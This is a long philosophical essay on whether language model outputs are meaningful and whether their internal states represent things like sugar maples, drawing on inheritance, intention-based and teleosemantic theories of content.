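Lederman and Mahowald think that copying is enough for a single word to refer, but not for a new sentence to mean something. They develop this view with *n-gram models*, simple programs that choose each word using only the *n* − 1 words before it. Their crudest, a unigram model (*n* = 1), uses no preceding words and picks each word at random, while a bigram model (*n* = 2) uses one preceding word. If *n* is large enough, such as 1,000, the model reproduces passages of its corpus, and its sentences mean something for the same reason that photocopied ones do.

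Suppose that a corpus consists of 50 copies of "Sugar maples are deciduous" and 50 of "Garden hollies are evergreen". A bigram model chooses each word using only the word before it, so after "are" it produces "deciduous" and "evergreen" equally often. It therefore often produces "Sugar maples are evergreen", which isn't in the corpus, and it links "maples" to "evergreen" only through "are". Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar case, "Shakespeare wrote plays", and conclude that a bigram model's longer sentences probably have no meaning as a whole. If so, neither "Sugar maples are evergreen" nor "Sugar maples are deciduous" is true or false when the model produces it.

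By contrast, they imagine a program that takes a sentence someone has written and replaces each name with another name from its data. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is meaningful because its words and structure both come from meaningful human text, though from different places.

Lederman and Mahowald say that the program is *causally sensitive* to the structure of its input. Their rough test is whether its output would reliably have a certain feature if its data had it, and lack that feature if the data lacked it. The feature they propose is *intelligibility*, which a string has if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Grammar alone isn't enough, since some grammatical strings mean nothing. Current models seem to pass the test, because they overwhelmingly produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if developers trained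 them on it.

| How the text arises | Do single words refer? | Does a new sentence have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shapes the sand | No | No |
| A unigram model picks words at random | Yes | No |
| A bigram model looks at one preceding word | Yes | Probably not, beyond short phrases |
| A program swaps the names in a human sentence | Yes | Yes |
| A current model uses the preceding text as a whole | Yes | Yes, if the model is sensitive to intelligibility |

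The test does not depend on whether the model's statements are true. A model that calls sugar maples evergreen 70% of the time, because its corpus does so equally often, passes as easily as an accurate model.

The training objective therefore matters somewhat, because it has to produce a model of the right kind. Next-token prediction helps to do this. In the corpus of maples and hollies, the bigram model's loss on the last word is 0.69 nats, since it gives the actual word a probability of 0.5. A model that uses one more preceding word can distinguish maples from hollies and reduce that loss to 0. Ordinary text is far more varied, so reducing the loss requires using much more of the preceding text, which helps the model produce coherent sentences.

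### A new name for a new thing

A word can inherit its reference only if someone has used it that way before, so Lederman and Mahowald see a problem with names that a model invents. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did invent it, no text in the training data used it for him.

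In a second case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Lederman and Mahowald think current models can do this. Suppose the model draws a maple and calls its lowest branch "Orrin". If it then writes "Orrin is longer than the branch above it", the sentence seems to be true or false of the drawing. Nobody has used "Orrin" for this branch before, since the branch didn't exist until the model drew it.

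Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where human intentions might supply the missing reference:

- The people who judge answers in preference training might supply it. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task nearly as well.
- The developers might supply it. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended every reading to stand for some temperature. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
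- The user might supply it by asking for a name. But a program that generates prompts at random could produce the same request by chance, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader might supply it by interpreting the answer. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but it threatens to make too much meaningful. If a species of frog evolved to croak before rain with a sound like "rain", people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

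Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model might have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a system has these if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well, by giving accurate predictions in many situations without much effort. A model that met this standard could name a branch much as a person does. This solution depends on interpretationism, which not all philosophers accept.

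A model may be able to use inherited words to introduce new names more freely than they allow. Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description. If the model writes "Call the lowest branch Orrin", then "lowest" and "branch" have inherited meanings, and together they pick out one part of the drawing. One would still have to explain how a system without intentions can name anything, rather than just produce a sentence that reads as if it did. In any case, "maple" is an old word, so the problem doesn't affect the sentence about sugar maples.

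### Words without a thing at the end of the chain

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who study language and the brain, object that the argument covers only some words. They accept that one can trace "Peano" or "water" back to a thing, but they think words such as "democracy" and "love" trace back to concepts that people use to organise what they know and feel. Other words depend on who is speaking. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is.

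Koch partly answers this. He extends Kripke's account to *paradigm terms*, words that people can introduce by pointing to examples and applying the word to everything of the same type. He counts "elm tree", "money" and "point guard" among them. Lederman and Mahowald's account extends further, because it concerns meaning as well as reference. If "democracy" expresses a human concept, a model's copy of the word can inherit that meaning.

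"Here" remains a problem because its reference changes with each use, so a model has no fixed reference to inherit. Grindrod accepts that much more work is needed on such words. Speakers often settle what they refer to with a gesture or by relying on what everyone present can see, and a model usually has neither.

The maple sentence is one of the easier cases, but Kripke's theory alone doesn't explain how it can be false. Even if "sugar maples" refers to the trees, the sentence isn't false unless "evergreen" also has a meaning. People can define that word as "keeping green leaves all year" without pointing to any example, so a defender needs something like Lederman and Mahowald's account to explain it. "That maple is evergreen" would be harder to explain, since which tree it is about depends on the occasion.

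Baggio and Murphy also observe that models process tokens, which may not be words. The tokeniser for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that pieces like "lessness" have any history of use. Lederman and Mahowald have a good answer, which is that the size of the pieces doesn't matter. A photocopier responds to patches of ink, but it reliably turns words into words. If a model that works with single letters did the same, its words would inherit their meanings.

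The deepest disagreement is over whether human words refer at all. Baggio and Murphy hold that only people do. On their view, words prompt us to assemble concepts, and Luke's text message is about Peano because of what goes on in Luke's mind and his reader's. If they are right, externalism is mistaken about people as well as machines, and a model has no reference to inherit from human words. They also ask readers to imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences. Mandelkern and Linzen's view implies that this model's words would refer to nothing, even if it wrote as fluently and accurately as a model trained on Wikipedia.

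### A false sentence from a model that represents nothing

Despite these objections, Baggio and Murphy agree that it matters whether people can call a model's output false. They suggest that a text can be about electrons, and so open to correction, even if the system that generated it can't refer to electrons.

On the inheritance view, when a model writes "Sugar maples are evergreen", the sentence is false because its words mean what they mean in English and sugar maples shed their leaves. It is false for the same reason whether training rewarded the model for truth, for matching the corpus or for pleasing its judges.

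But a false sentence about maples doesn't show that anything in the model represents them. Suppose a forestry author wrote "Sugar maples are deciduous" and a typesetter accidentally replaced the last word with "evergreen". The printed sentence is false, but neither the author nor the typesetter is mistaken about maples, and the printing press doesn't represent them at all. A language model could likewise produce a false sentence about maples even if its internal states track only which words go together. So the sceptics could be right that a model's states are about text even though its sentences are about trees.

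## The case that someone's intentions decide

A word can inherit more than one reference. In Britain, "sycamore" means a kind of maple, but in North America it usually means a plane tree. "Sycamores are maples" is true in British English and false in American English. If a forester says it, we can ask her which tree she meant. A language model has learned the word from both British and American writers, so the word's history leaves two trees it could refer to when the model uses it.

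Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that every word raises a version of this problem and that only intentions can solve it. Their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* has two premises:

1. What someone's words literally mean on an occasion depends on certain intentions of hers.
2. Language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

If both are true, "Sugar maples are evergreen" is neither true nor false when a model produces it, no matter what its training rewarded or where it got the words.

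### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. On the listeners' interpretation, what she said is true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

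Other sentences leave different things open. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" doesn't settle who wore the glasses or whose they were. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

In these cases, the language allows several interpretations, and intentions determine which one applies. "Sugar maple" doesn't seem to need this, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and the same ones could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them meanings in a particular language, but something has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she could mean footwear or, in British English, the storage space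 of a car. Her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But she can't use a word to mean whatever she likes. In Toronto, she couldn't properly use "boot" for part of a car, because she would have no reason to expect her listeners to understand.

The general argument is less convincing than the examples. It shows that something must connect the string "sugar maples" to English rather than to some other possible language, but the connection might not require an intention from whoever or whatever produces the string. A model's sentence might be in English because the model learned from English text.

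### What the model is supposed to lack

These intentions don't have to be conscious plans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker has an *implicit* intention to communicate a thought when that thought explains what she says. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, and her concept of the animal led her to say "bat". A child can meet this condition without knowing what a convention is.

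They give several reasons for denying that a language model can meet it. One is that a model turns each token into a vector, and the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or cricket. But this is true only of the model's first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that current models then adjust each vector according to the surrounding text. The vector for "racket" ends up in one region near "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite experiments on BERT, an earlier language model, as evidence that models separate word senses in this way.

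Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans. Nothing in the network marks its vectors as standing for language rather than, say, the brain activity of a fish. Similarly, though, signals from the eye and the ear are both electrical pulses, and nothing in a single neuron shows what its pulses are about, yet people can still have thoughts about what they see.

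Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining reason is the most substantial. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she works out which places the names refer to, remembers which train runs between them and puts the answer into words. A model given the same question calculates which tokens are likely to follow it. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the model has no memories of either place to consult.

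This is partly a claim about what is inside the model. They define implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and have properties that vary systematically with those of the things. By that definition, a model with internal states that mapped the stations and the lines between them would have at least part of what they say it lacks. The second premise therefore needs more support than the observation that models calculate probabilities.

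### Meaning by pretence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even if a model's outputs are meaningless, people can learn a lot from them because readers supply the meaning. Suppose an ant happens to trace "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand, and Sita sees it. She would probably read it as a sentence, as if a competent English speaker had written it, even though she knows no one did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning supplied in this way *ersatz meaning*.

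Readers choose the interpretation most useful to them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot's answer mentions a bat, she will take the word to mean the animal, since that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach her something. Taking it to mean sports equipment would be unhelpful, but on this view it wouldn't strictly be a misunderstanding, because the chatbot's word has no meaning for her to get wrong.

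Pretence explains why the strings seem meaningful, but it doesn't explain why reading them as English works so well. A reader who systematically took a model's word "maples" to mean hollies would acquire many false beliefs, while taking it to mean maples would give her mostly true ones. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from people who used the word for maples, but this relies on the same history that the inheritance view says gives the model's word its reference.

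Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. They deny that language models preserve meaning in a similar way. If a community wrote the same strings as we do but meant wildly different things by them, a model trained on its writing would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistics that normally accompany intelligible text.

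This example may be a weaker objection to inherited meaning than they suggest. The two models would be identical inside, but their words would come from different communities, just as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. The people who wrote the second model's corpus would also understand its outputs. The example is evidence against the idea that a model's weights alone determine what its words mean, but defenders of inherited meaning don't hold that.

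### Rats, cats and a stopped watch

Opponents of the argument disagree about which premise to reject. In 2021 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected the first, arguing that a name can refer, without any intention, to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model might then refer to a famous boxer whenever it used the name "Muhammad", even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. In 2025 Cappelen and Dever rejected the second premise, defending the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models could have the undemanding intention that reference may require.

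Stone and Stojnić accept that models probably have no intentions to communicate. A model's reward depends on how well a text continues the conversation, so nothing guarantees that the model will consistently favour texts that express a particular thought. But they reject the first premise for people as well as machines.

Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false about rats and loses the point, although she didn't intend to talk about rats and the thought that led to her words was about cats. If meaning had to follow intention, it would be hard to explain why what she said is false.

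In another of their examples, a doctor wants a patient to have her medicine at six o'clock. It is five, but his watch stopped at four, so he says "in two hours". A nurse who gives the medicine at seven can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The nurse's understanding of the sentence isn't an illusion just because the doctor had a different time in mind.

These cases seem to conflict with Sita's bat, where intention appeared to decide. Stone and Stojnić's theory of words can explain both. When people speak, an idea activates several entries in a mental dictionary, and the most active entry shapes the sounds that follow. Which word someone has used depends on which entry was most active and where that entry came from. "Racket", for example, is two words, one for sports equipment, which goes back to Arabic, and one for a loud noise, which goes back to Middle English. The quiz contestant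 selected the entry for "rats" by mistake. Sita selected the word for the animal, as she intended, but on this account the selection determines which word she used.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a language model also selects words, since training separates the patterns for the two words spelled "racket" and these patterns then guide its output. The model acquired the patterns from people who used the two words, so it produces one of those words with its ordinary meaning. It only needs to conform to the conventions of English, not take part in them. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

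On this account, "Sugar maples are evergreen" is false when a model writes it. "Sycamores are maples" is harder to judge. If the earlier text is about Yorkshire woods, the model may well select the British word. If nothing in the conversation indicates a country, the model's internal pattern may lie between the two uses, and it isn't clear that the model has selected either word.

Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions settle what pronouns refer to. Readers find something wrong with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". They take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though reading it as Thatcher would make much better sense. The sentence still sounds wrong if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English assigns the pronoun to the person in the matching position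 in the first half of the sentence.

Such rules sometimes leave more than one interpretation. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz poked Phil in response or that she joined in and poked Stanley. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence has a different structure on each reading, and that the structure settles who "him" is. Something must still determine which structure a speaker has produced. Their evidence about models mainly concerns word senses, and it is less clear what inside a model would determine the structure.

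Stone and Stojnić's theory treats names that a model invents differently. GPT-4 described a "Marion Starlight" whose life matched Robespierre's, and Lederman and Mahowald suggested that the model might have intended to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who writes the same description while trying to describe Paul Barras, another figure of the French Revolution, but misremembers the facts. They think the friend's text would still be about Robespierre. If so, GPT-4's text could be about him without the model intending it, although someone could reasonably reply that the friend had written something false about Barras.

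### Designers who want true answers

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler accepts that meaning depends on intentions but looks for them in the people who built the system. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although no one at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the programmers and employees had a general intention that such messages refer to the right customers.

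Wheeler rejects Koch's argument that a model joins the chains through which people pass on names. He says training uses posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. He thinks a model's words refer because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers and largely succeeded. In the same way, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth because it does what its makers designed it to do, even though it has no intentions.

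This view allows for error. A faulty thermostat displays a falsehood, and a chatbot whose designers wanted true answers about trees doesn't do what they intended when it writes "Sugar maples are evergreen". Wheeler's comparison with counting is less persuasive, because a count of "and" doesn't produce sentences that contain the word, whereas a model does. He supports his description of training partly with ChatGPT's account of how it works. ChatGPT told him that this account reproduces public documents and doesn't come from looking at its own internal states.

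Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions determine what a chatbot's individual sentences mean. They contrast chatbots with older programs that turn a weather simulation into a written forecast, where engineers decided what information to express and which words would express it. No engineer decided when ChatGPT should write "those pieces" or what the phrase should refer to. The thermostat resembles the weather program, since its makers connected the display to a sensor. Wheeler's designers intend only, in general, that answers should be true, so the meaning of each word must come from somewhere else. Wheeler partly accepts this, because he says that the training posts must have come from people who meant something by them.

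### Roman concrete

A general aim might be enough to give content to a model's internal states, according to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026). Etiological functions come from a thing's history, such as those that training may give a model's states. The abstract instead proposes *deployment functions*, which depend on what people want a system to do.

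On this account, a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if developers trained it only to predict text. A part of the system then has the function of doing whatever it does that helps the system perform its function.

The second step answers an objection that Hurshman raised in 2024. Engineers don't write the internal workings of a neural network by hand, and they often don't know what its parts do, so it is hard to see how they could intend a part to do anything. The abstract replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea,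 and the plates help it do so. On the abstract's account, forming plates is therefore the minerals' function.

Suppose a botanic garden takes a base model, trained only to predict text, and deploys it to answer visitors' questions about trees. The model now has the function of answering truly, even though judges never rewarded it for accuracy. If one of its states becomes active for trees that shed their leaves, and this helps it give true answers, the state has the function of carrying the information that a tree sheds its leaves. When the state stays inactive for sugar maples and the model answers "evergreen", the state misrepresents them. If "evergreen" was the more common word in its corpus, that answer would be a success by the standard of its training, even though it fails at the task the garden gave it.

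Butlin would object that this is only a new use, or expedient function, which doesn't fix content. The reply in the abstract is that researchers who study the insides of models usually want to explain and prevent failures in the tasks people currently use the models for. Functions acquired in training may not match those tasks.

The garden's purpose sets the model's aim, but it doesn't settle what the model's states represent. A state that registered only how often "deciduous" follows "sugar maples are" could also help produce true answers, by carrying information about words. To know what a state represents, one still has to find out how it helps produce those answers.

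### Two users and one model

Suppose a linguist uses the same model to estimate which phrases are common online. She enters "Sugar maples are", and the model gives "evergreen" a high probability. If the phrase is common, the model has done what she wanted. But when a visitor to the garden asks about sugar maples and the model answers "evergreen", it has failed. The weights are the same in both cases, and much of the internal activity may be too.

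The natural response is to make functions relative to a use. A stone can be both a doorstop and a paperweight, and be good at one job and bad at the other. Likewise, a state in the model could have the function of carrying information about trees in the garden's use and about phrases in the linguist's. But then what the state represents also depends on the use, so there is no single answer to what it represents.

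A state can have the same content for users with different purposes. A third user might want convincing falsehoods about trees for a quiz. If the leaf-shedding state helps the model avoid true answers, it does so by carrying information about which trees shed their leaves, as it does in the garden example. It then represents the same thing for both users, although only one wants true sentences.

Content of this kind depends at least partly on what people use the model for. If the garden closed and people stopped using the model, its states would lose the function that the garden gave them, even though nothing inside the model had changed. A frog's state doesn't depend on anyone's plans in this way. Wheeler agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that an accidental duplicate of the model would refer to nothing, but the duplicate could acquire states about maples as soon as the garden deployed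 it.

However, the content doesn't come from the users in the way that a printed page's content comes from its author. No one at the garden interprets the leaf-shedding state or even needs to know that it exists. The garden sets the standard of success, and the model's own organisation determines which states help to meet it and how.

The LessWrong post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that a system might also need to maintain its own reference. Designers can decide what counts as an error in a device, but the device may also have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances to keep it directed at the same thing. The post argues that these mechanisms themselves imply a standard of error, even in systems that evolved without a designer. The garden's base model has no mechanism to keep its leaf-shedding state in line with the trees. An assistant that looked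 up each species in a handbook and corrected its answer when the two disagreed would do some of this maintenance itself, although the garden would still have chosen the handbook.

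## Whether training selects for tracking maples, talk of maples or human opinion

Suppose training has strengthened a state that makes "deciduous" more probable in answers about sugar maples. The state carries information about the trees, which shed their leaves. It also carries information about how writers use the phrase "sugar maple", since they often put "deciduous" after it, and about what judges believe, since they approve of the word. As long as writers and judges are right about sugar maples, the usage and the beliefs match the facts about the trees, so the history of rewards is consistent with training having kept the state for tracking any of the three.

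Anyone who derives content from selection has to choose between them. Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty about the frog in 1990.

### A fly, a meal or a small dark thing

In Fodor's example, the flies in a frog's habitat are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Detecting flies therefore helped frogs exactly as much as detecting small, dark, moving things did. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, so selection doesn't seem to settle which its state represents. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which uses teleosemantic ideas in a theory of content for AI systems, also mentions this complaint.

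The difficulty remains even if some small, dark things aren't flies, because selection favours whole chains of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Every step helps explain why the trait spread, so each is a candidate for its function. Training produces a similar chain. A state tracks which trees shed their leaves, this helps the model predict what people write, and better predictions lower the loss.

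Another of the encyclopedia's examples is closer to a language model. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-poor mud where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor mud, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

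These bacteria can detect the mud only through the magnetic field, and a text-only model can detect maples only through text. The bar magnet changes which way the bacteria swim without moving the mud, and a flood of hoax pages about evergreen sugar maples would similarly change the model's state without changing the trees. The model would then be mistaken if its state was about the trees, but not if it was about the pages.

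Fred Dretske, who introduced the bacteria into this debate, suggested that a creature's state can be about a distant thing if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer signs would then match the state. A language model can learn many new descriptions of a bare tree, but a sceptic will reply that these are all text. Philosophers also dispute whether Dretske's suggestion works for animals.

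### What the user of the signal needs

Millikan chooses between the descriptions by looking at how a system uses a signal. On her theory, every representation goes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In the frog, the visual system produces the state, and the machinery that moves the tongue consumes it. That machinery's function is to get food, so the state means that there is frog food nearby.

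Papineau also looks at use, but focuses on the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have. A heart that pumps properly has done its job even if the lungs fail to oxygenate the blood. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it catches a fly, even if the frog can't digest it. He concludes that the frog's state represents a flying insect, not a source of nutrients.

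A language model processes text in successive *layers*, so its earlier layers can count as the producer and its later layers as the consumer. In pre-training, the later layers succeed when they give a high probability to the author's next word. Their success depends on the state produced by the earlier layers corresponding to what the author is about to write. If the author wrongly believes that maples are evergreen and is about to write "evergreen", a state that corresponded to the trees would make the prediction worse.

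Millikan's method therefore seems to give a pre-trained model content about text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar conclusion about word embeddings, the vectors that some programs assign to words. He argues that the vectors both describe and direct, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

A defender might object that writers usually write "deciduous" because the trees shed their leaves, so the trees help explain the later layers' success. But the trees are too remote a cause by Papineau's standard. A model that correctly predicts an author's mistake has done its immediate job, just as the heart does when it pumps blood.

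Millikan's theory also covers signals between individuals, so preference training can introduce a different consumer of the model's sentences, the person who judges them. Suppose that judges tap trees on the model's advice and approve of the advice only if sap runs. They need the model's sentences to correspond to maples, and training shapes the model to meet that need. If the judges instead pick whichever answer sounds familiar, they don't need that correspondence. On Millikan's theory, the sentences would then be about maples in the first case and about the judges' opinions in the second.

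### What the state responds to

Karen Neander looks at causes instead. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so they can't have been selected to respond to it. They were selected to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, so that is what the state represents. A frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a lead pellet, but a brain-damaged frog does make one when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

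Paul Pietroski's imaginary *kimu* show how far the two theories can diverge. These creatures are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable state that is caused by red things. Those with the mutation climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the *snorf*, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", while on Neander's theory it means "red".

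Something similar could happen in preference training. Suppose judges check every fact, and answers in an encyclopedic style are usually true. Training might then strengthen a state that responds to that style. The state seems to mean "this answer is true" by Millikan's method, because the judges needed true answers, while by Neander's it represents the style. Neander's answer seems better here, because it explains why the model would confidently give a false answer in the right style.

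Neander also needs to explain why seeing something red isn't merely detecting the light it reflects. She proposes that a state represents the more distant of two things if selection favoured responding to the nearer one only as a means of responding to the distant one. Under this rule, pre-training doesn't make a model's states represent maples, because responding to the text isn't a means of responding to the trees. If judges check answers against the trees, however, responding to the words "sugar maple" in a question is useful as a means of giving an answer that fits the trees.

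This application requires a generous view of what the model responds to, because only tokens affect it while it answers, and the trees influence it only through what people wrote earlier. Someone who thinks this link is too indirect will say that the model is no more sensitive to maples than a frog's eyes are to nutrition. Neander also proposed her theory only for sensory states, and it isn't clear that a language model has any.

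### Which relation explains success

Nicholas Shea starts from the task a system performs. The system must achieve some outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, and selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must have stabilised that outcome. Its internal states must also relate to the world in ways the system can exploit. A state may correlate with something, or relations among states may mirror relations among things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. What the states represent depends on which relation explains the system's success.

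In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams argues that the two stages of training set different tasks. Pre-training adjusts a model according to how probable words are, even when the most probable continuation makes poor sense. Later training tends to reject outputs *because* they are inappropriate in meaning, so the model's task can come to include giving true answers. (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that this later training redirects the states only towards human beliefs.)

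However, training a model on a task about text doesn't guarantee that its internal states are about text. Suppose someone predicts what a forester will write in her diary by working out the season. The predictions are about words, but they succeed because the predictor keeps track of the season. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that the function of a model's weights depends on their role in reducing the loss, and that building an internal model of a game board can serve this function.

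Shea's method is therefore the most favorable to the claim that pre-training can produce content about maples. A defender of that claim would still have to show that a state's correlation with the trees explains the model's predictions better than its correlation with words does. In the invented corpus where 70% of the texts call sugar maples evergreen, the correlation with words explains the predictions better, because the model predicts the texts best by repeating the error at the same rate.

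| How the content depends on selection | After pre-training alone | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what the consumer needs | What the author is about to write | Maples, if judges need the answer to fit them; otherwise what judges approve of |
| Neander: what the system responds to | Text about maples | Maples, if an indirect link through text is enough; otherwise text |
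| Shea: which relation explains success | Text, or maples if tracking them explains the predictions | The same choice, but the task can now include giving true answers |

### When nearly everyone is wrong

The three descriptions lead to different verdicts when people are wrong. Suppose that in some society 98 of every 100 texts about sugar maples describe them as evergreen, and judges prefer that answer 95% of the time. A model that matches the texts starts with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the false answer. If $\beta$ is 0.5, ideal preference training multiplies these odds by 19², to about 17,700 to 1. The model then almost always answers that sugar maples are evergreen.

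If the state behind this answer is about what people write or believe, it is correct, and a model that answered "deciduous" would have a faulty one. If the state is about the trees, it is wrong, and so are nearly everyone's beliefs about them.

Many people who believe the falsehood have never seen a sugar maple and learned it from the same texts as the model. Their belief is presumably still about the trees, and therefore mistaken. A sceptic who says that the model is not mistaken must identify something these people have and the model lacks that makes their words refer to the trees.

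A defender has a different problem, which is to explain why we should choose a description that fits the rewards less well than another. Suppose the judges have observed 19 other kinds of tree and are right about them all, and the model has a state that becomes active for trees said to be evergreen. Rewards for this state fit the description "keeps its leaves" in 19 cases out of 20, but they fit "people believe that it keeps its leaves" in all 20.

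Papineau's example of the cautious monkeys doesn't show that training selects for tracking maples. The monkeys' eagle call could mean "eagle" even if clouds caused most of the calls, because the monkeys gained nothing from false alarms. But the model gets the full reward when it calls sugar maples evergreen.

Papineau discusses a closer case, in which an inflated view of their own social standing makes people more enterprising, so the belief is useful because it is false. He argues that such a belief has two functions, boosting self-esteem and guiding people towards what they want, and that only the second determines its content. The belief can boost someone's self-esteem even if it is false, but it has to be true to guide her towards what she wants. If she enters a popularity contest to win $100, for example, her inflated view won't win her the prize.

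The defender can use this distinction only if truth was at some point useful to the model in a way that depended on the trees. It was for the 19 other trees, because the judges had seen them and would have given different verdicts if the leaves had been different. For sugar maples, an old mistake determined the verdict whatever the trees were like. The defender can therefore say that the state has the function of tracking leaves and that training also rewarded it when it failed to do so. The sceptic can reply that the judges' beliefs were the immediate cause of the reward in all 20 cases.

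If people were wrong about every tree, the defender should give up the claim. A state can have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau points out, but sperm exist because some succeeded. Tracking leaves, though, couldn't explain why training kept the state if it had never improved a prediction or earned a reward.

John Haugeland doubted that selection could ever make a whole group mistaken. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe his example of birds that have come to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies around them are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland says that we can't call this a mistake about yellow, because only the birds' normal response determines what they are supposed to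 detect, and they normally respond to the stripes too.

Millikan's method suggests that the birds' state could mean "poisonous", because avoiding a butterfly helps them only if it is poisonous. The whole species would then be wrong about the striped ones, and each bird that makes this mistake misses a meal. This answer is harder to give for the model in the society with the false belief, because the model loses nothing by being wrong.

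Haugeland thought that representing things objectively requires expecting them to be consistent, and that people show this expectation when they use different tests for the same property. For example, they can check the colour of a butterfly by eye, with an instrument or by chemical analysis. A model would be doing something similar if it came across photographs of bare sugar maples in January, noticed that they conflicted with what it had read and tried to resolve the conflict. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment to consistency might itself depend on functions that learning or culture has produced, so it needn't count against teleosemantics.

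### Children and their parents' approval

Children also learn words from people who approve or correct them. When a child points at a tree and says "maple", her parents praise her if they think it is one, even when they are wrong. Her word still comes to refer to maples rather than to whatever her parents believe are maples. So the fact that a model learns from approval doesn't by itself show that its word refers to human opinion.

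Coelho Mollo and Millière also compare models with people, likening training text to testimony. Their comparison is about where a learner gets its information, while the case of children is about what the learner is rewarded for.

The comparison with children shows that a reward based on someone's opinion doesn't automatically produce content about opinion, but it leaves open whether a model's states are about maples. Children differ from models in ways that might explain why children's words refer to the world.

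One difference is that the child can see the tree while her parents correct her. On Neander's theory this matters directly, because selection can favour only responses that a system is able to make. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, perception is one way for information to arrive, but what matters is whether success depends on the trees. Success can depend on them even for a learner who sees nothing, if the people judging her responses look at the trees.

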